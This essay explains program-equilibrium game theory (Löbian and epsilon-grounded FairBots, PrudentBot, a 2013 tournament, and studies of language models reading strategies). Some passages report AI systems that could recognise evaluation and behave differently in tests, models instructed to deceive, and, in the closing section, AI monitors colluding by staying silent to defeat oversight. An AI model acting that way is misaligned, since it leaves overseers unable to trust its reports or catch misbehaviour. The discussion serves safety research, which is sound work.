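Suppose pirate 1 uses private random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. Each of the other two detects a defection in simulation with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. The chance that both hire lawyers is therefore at most 9/16, and even at that rate pirate 1 averages 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Both figures exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

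Cooper and colleagues then prove that no cleverer simulation would help. They consider all programs that use the other players' code only by running it, and require that no program can stop the others from halting merely by changing its move. Without shared randomness, such programs can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Programs that compare source code can, by Tennenholtz's theorem, because each pirate gets 10 from full cooperation and the others could hold any one of them to 9. Comparing source code is more fragile, but it allows some forms of cooperation that programs can't sustain if they respond only to their opponents' behaviour.

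The limitation doesn't affect games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. In these games, private random numbers are enough to achieve any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, again provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The game in which player 1 must punish the right culprit has this form, and full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

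### The two FairBots against each other

To avoid CliqueBot's fragility, one player might submit the Löbian FairBot and the other the epsilon-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that these programs cooperate with each other.

Let L be the Löbian FairBot and E the epsilon-grounded FairBot, and let A be the statement "E cooperates with L". As before, □A means that PA proves A. PA can prove each of these lines:

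1. □A → L cooperates with E, because L cooperates whenever it finds a proof of A.
2. L cooperates with E → A, because E either cooperates at once or copies L.
3. □A → A, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

L therefore finds a proof of A and cooperates. E cooperates too, either immediately or after running L once. There is no regress, because L searches for a proof and never runs E. If ε is at most 2/3, the pair is also a program equilibrium, since neither player could earn more than 3 against the other's program.

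PA describes whole numbers and has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld treats E as a deterministic program that receives a random string of zeros and ones as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, E cooperates at once when the first three digits are all 0. Line 2 then needs only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and all other strings.

One variant of the Löbian FairBot looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates." Line 2 is already that statement, so this variant cooperates with E without needing Löb's theorem.

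PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot defects against it. Oesterheld relaxed this requirement so that PrudentBot only needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The epsilon-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

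With θ = 0.95, for example, PrudentBot cooperates with an epsilon-grounded FairBot that uses ε = 0.01 but defects against one that uses ε = 0.1. In the second case PrudentBot's player averages 1.3 and the FairBot's player 0.9, although both would have earned 3 with a slightly lower θ or ε. Authors who write their programs separately can't match θ and ε exactly, so the FairBot's author has a reason to keep ε small and PrudentBot's author has a reason not to set θ too close to 1.

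## How the two methods compare, and what they show about AI systems

Both FairBots cooperate with copies of themselves, with reworded copies and with each other, so a player choosing between them has to compare what each one requires and what can go wrong.

| | Löbian FairBot | Epsilon-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs from the opponent** | Code it can prove things about | Code it can run |
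| **Guarantee** | Never cooperates with a defector, if its proof system is sound | Cooperates with a defector with probability ε |
| **Main cost** | Searching for a proof | About 1/ε nested simulations against a copy |
| **How it fails** | Finds no proof within its limit | Reaches a time limit before the simulations end |

The two methods' guarantees differ only slightly, since a player can choose a very low ε. The difference in what they require matters more. Suppose an opponent counts to a trillion and then cooperates. A simulation has to run the whole count, but a short proof can show that the count ends and the program then cooperates. Other programs run quickly but are hard to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. However, that proof, written out step by step, may far exceed the Löbian FairBot's limit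 on proof length.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Filan notes that two Löbian FairBots need a fixed amount, roughly what it takes to prove Löb's theorem, whereas the simulations take longer as ε shrinks. But 99 nested simulations of a short program take only a fraction of a second, and an exhaustive proof search would take far longer. Filan suggests combining the methods in a program that looks for a proof first and simulates its opponent if it finds none.

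### When time runs out

On a real computer, both programs need a time limit. If the limit allows 50 nested simulations, two epsilon-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1 rarely reach it. With ε = 0.01 they reach it in about 60 percent of games, and the limit would have to allow about 530 simulations to reduce that to one game in 200. A smaller ε protects a player better against defectors but makes cooperation more likely to fail for lack of time.

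Programs differ in what they do when they reach their resource limits. BudgetBot, which has a one-second limit, can time out against the epsilon-grounded FairBot and defect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* concludes more generally that any program with limited resources can fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses. A Löbian FairBot fails in the same way if its limit on proof length is too low, but its failure is predictable because the same two programs always produce the same result, whereas two epsilon-grounded FairBots may cooperate in one game and time out in the next.

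### The same asymmetry in both programs

The mirror program's rule is equally consistent with mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both FairBots are written to favor cooperation. The Löbian FairBot does this by trying to prove that its opponent cooperates, and the epsilon-grounded FairBot does it by sometimes cooperating without simulating its opponent.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs reverses their results. The Löbian FairBot becomes CUPOD, and two copies of CUPOD defect. The epsilon-grounded FairBot becomes a program that defects at once with probability ε and otherwise copies its opponent. Two copies of this program always defect, for the same reason that two copies of the original always cooperate.

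Filan compares the Löbian FairBot to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says that the author has to set up the good prophecy and not the bad one. The program can't make this choice, because its code doesn't include the payoffs. The author has to know which outcome is better, and the other player's author has to choose the same one. If they choose differently, one program can exploit the other, as DUPOC exploits CUPOD. If one player submits the epsilon-grounded FairBot and the other its swapped version, both with ε = 0.1, each program cooperates about half the time, and the players' payoffs average about 1.9 and 2.1, respectively.

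In the prisoner's dilemma the programmers can easily agree, since both prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. Oesterheld mentions games with many ways to cooperate, which divide the gains differently. In those games, two programmers could each build in the version of cooperation that favors them, and neither method provides a way to settle the difference.

### Proofs, simulations and neural networks

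Most modern AI systems are large neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers rather than a few readable lines of code. Cooper and colleagues argue that proving anything about the output of such a network may be difficult or impossible. Anyone who has a copy of the network can easily run it, so they consider simulation more practical.

Filan replies that the proofs were never meant so literally. He sees them as a model of situations in which the parties have good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds when those beliefs fall short of proof. Oesterheld agrees but calls this reading "more metaphorical", with some distance between the mathematics and how it would actually work. The reading fits the original motivation. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), who also wrote the FairBot paper, present readable source code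 as the limiting case of the partial knowledge that real agents usually have about each other.

However, replacing proof with belief, as the metaphor does, loses the Löbian FairBot's main advantage, its guarantee against exploitation. That guarantee requires a sound proof system, and a well-founded belief can still be false. A program that acted on beliefs would sometimes cooperate with a defector, as the epsilon-grounded FairBot does, but its author couldn't set the error rate by choosing ε. It is also unclear whether the argument from Löb's theorem would still work for beliefs, since it uses exact facts about what PA can prove about its own proofs.

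The epsilon-grounded FairBot works because its opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. A neural network that noticed it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues observe that tests deter bad behavior only if the system can't distinguish test inputs from real ones, and they connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

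*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) takes a third approach, without proofs or simulations. Each player chooses a number instead of writing a program. A player's probability of cooperating rises with their own number and, γ (gamma) times as strongly, with the other player's. Each player adjusts their number in small steps, trying to raise only their own payoff.

With the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. A player who raises their own number a little therefore loses 1 for each unit of extra cooperation, and gains 3γ because the other player also becomes more cooperative. When both players start out equally likely to cooperate or defect, raising the number is worthwhile if γ is greater than 1/3. Todorov and colleagues derive the general formula for this threshold, and their simulations of several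 games match it closely.

They also tried a version in which a small neural network helps determine the probabilities. When the network started out insensitive to both players' numbers and had to learn to respond to them, training didn't reliably lead to cooperation. The model also leaves out an important part of the original problem, because the researchers fix γ in the basic version, so a player can't submit the equivalent of DefectBot, which ignores its opponent. The results therefore show how mutual dependence can make cooperation worthwhile, but not why a selfish player would accept that dependence.

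### Would AI systems reveal their code?

All of this assumes that each side can inspect the other. Oesterheld told Filan that this could literally happen with AI systems. He imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities. It could publish the system's source code to let others see how it will respond to them. People can't do this with their brains, which Oesterheld thinks partly explains why game theorists have paid little attention to program games.

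Institutions come closer, since others can read their constitutions and laws. Oesterheld compares a rule such as "we don't negotiate with terrorists" to a line in a country's source code. He considers such cases some evidence that AI systems could also become transparent to one another.

Filan points out that programs already play against each other when they trade shares or bid for advertising space, yet few people there have shown interest in mutual transparency. Oesterheld answers that trading is close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a firm doesn't want competitors to know how its trading program works. Auctions are often transparent in one direction, since the seller publishes the rule for choosing the winner. One-way transparency avoids the regress, because a player who publishes the mirror program first doesn't face another mirror program.

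The incentive to publish code therefore depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain 2 by making their cooperation conditional on each other's code, whereas a zero-sum game offers no joint gain. Many real relationships mix the two, and a company that would benefit from cooperating with a rival may still have trade secrets in the same code. Publication also helps only if the other side can check that the published code is the code that runs.

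An AI system could avoid some of these problems by writing a short program to play for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) that others can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify such a program, although the model that wrote it remains opaque. The owner would reveal only the program. Whether this works depends partly on how well AI systems can write and read strategic code.

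### The 2013 tournament

People tried the open-source game before AI systems could play it. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which every program played one round against every other, with ten seconds to choose a move. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

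This was partly luck. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points, although they behaved identically. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times, and on average the original winner came third and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

The program with the highest average score, entered by Quinn, cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it could easily run out of time and score nothing, instead of earning the one point for mutual defection. The second-place program was a version of MimicBot, the forerunner of the epsilon-grounded FairBot, with an extra check on how its opponent handled source code. This version never cooperated in the original tournament. Its author had expected many more programs of the same kind and much more mutual cooperation.

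The tournament's format was very close to the one-shot game, but the players were competing for rank, so lowering an opponent's score was useful in itself. Most of them also wrote very simple programs in an unfamiliar language. The tournament mainly shows that a program built to cooperate with similar programs gains little when few other players submit one. It is weaker evidence of what well-prepared players would do, and it took place before the main papers on either FairBot appeared.

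### Language models as readers of strategies

Language models now read and write code well enough to play such games themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the source code of 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments and masked the strategies' names so that the models couldn't rely on revealing names such as "Tit for Tat". In a harder version, they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings.

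The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with masked names and 84 percent with meaningless strings, so it was following the logic of the code and not just recognising famous strategies. Across the models tested, predictions were significantly less accurate for strategies that use random numbers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

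The task was easier than a FairBot's. The strategies played a repeated game and never read the opponent's code, so no model had to predict a program that was also predicting it. The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error that reduce the payoff by different amounts in the one-shot game. A player who mistakes a defector for a cooperator gets 0 instead of 1, while one who mistakes a FairBot for a defector and defects against it gets about 1 instead of 3.

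In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten matches, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The copies instructed to use deception where it helped did not substantially outscore their opponents, which suggests that readable code limits what deception can achieve. But each match again had ten rounds, and the players could revise their code between matches, so they could reward and punish each other in ways that a one-shot game doesn't allow.

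*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used nine strategies, each a short text in plain English rather than code. In each round one player, the dictator, either shared a sum of money equally or took all of it, and the other player could do nothing. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each strategy played both roles against all nine, including itself, making 81 decisions.

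One strategy, Mirror, begins "I will treat you as you would treat me" and shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Two Mirrors face the same regress as two mirror programs, and Glass notes that sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules. The model chose sharing. In a related case, where it had to work out how a population of Mirrors would behave, it reasoned that the strategy is cooperative and resembles tit for tat. Mirror scored highest of the nine strategies.

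Mirror's text lacks the asymmetry, so the asymmetry came from the judge. Glass defends the model's choice as the one that someone writing such a text would have intended. A proof search works only with the symbols in the code, so it cannot take intentions into account.

Glass had two other models repeat all the decisions, and their decisions matched the first model's in 97.5 and 96.3 percent of cases. None of the disagreements involved Mirror. This is good evidence that current models interpret reciprocity in the same cooperative way, but that may be because they learned from similar texts. The game was also more favorable to cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma used here. Receiving one share made up for giving about five, whereas here a cooperator gives the other player three times what it loses. A single judge also interpreted both players' strategies, whereas in a program game each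 side relies on its own program. If two judges resolved the regress differently, one player could share while the other took everything.

### When cooperation is unwanted

Cooperation between AI systems isn't always good for people. Some safety methods have one AI system monitor another, or have two systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. Duclaux and colleagues point out that these methods fail if the systems collude. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means staying silent.

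Systems in this position would rarely have each other's full code, but they might know that they come from the same company or be able to ask each other questions. Duclaux and colleagues modelled such partial knowledge with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing a program that it would cooperate with under full transparency. The researchers varied how much the probabilities revealed, worked out the equilibria, and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

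More transparency generally brought more cooperation. At low transparency, full cooperation was not an equilibrium, and above a sharp threshold every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that demanded stronger evidence before cooperating needed more transparency. Transparency matters because a program can punish defection only if it can detect it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change their behavior without changing what the other player observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection.

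The single sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but the transition was less clean. The results also come from a small set of programs that the researchers selected. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same pattern in advanced language models but acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and those models.

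If the pattern carries over, the designer of a monitoring system should limit what the AI systems can learn about each other. Two charities whose AI systems need to cooperate would instead want those systems to learn about each other. The same AI system might be monitored and also need to cooperate with outside partners. If its owner published its code to win those partners' trust, the system monitoring it could also read that code.
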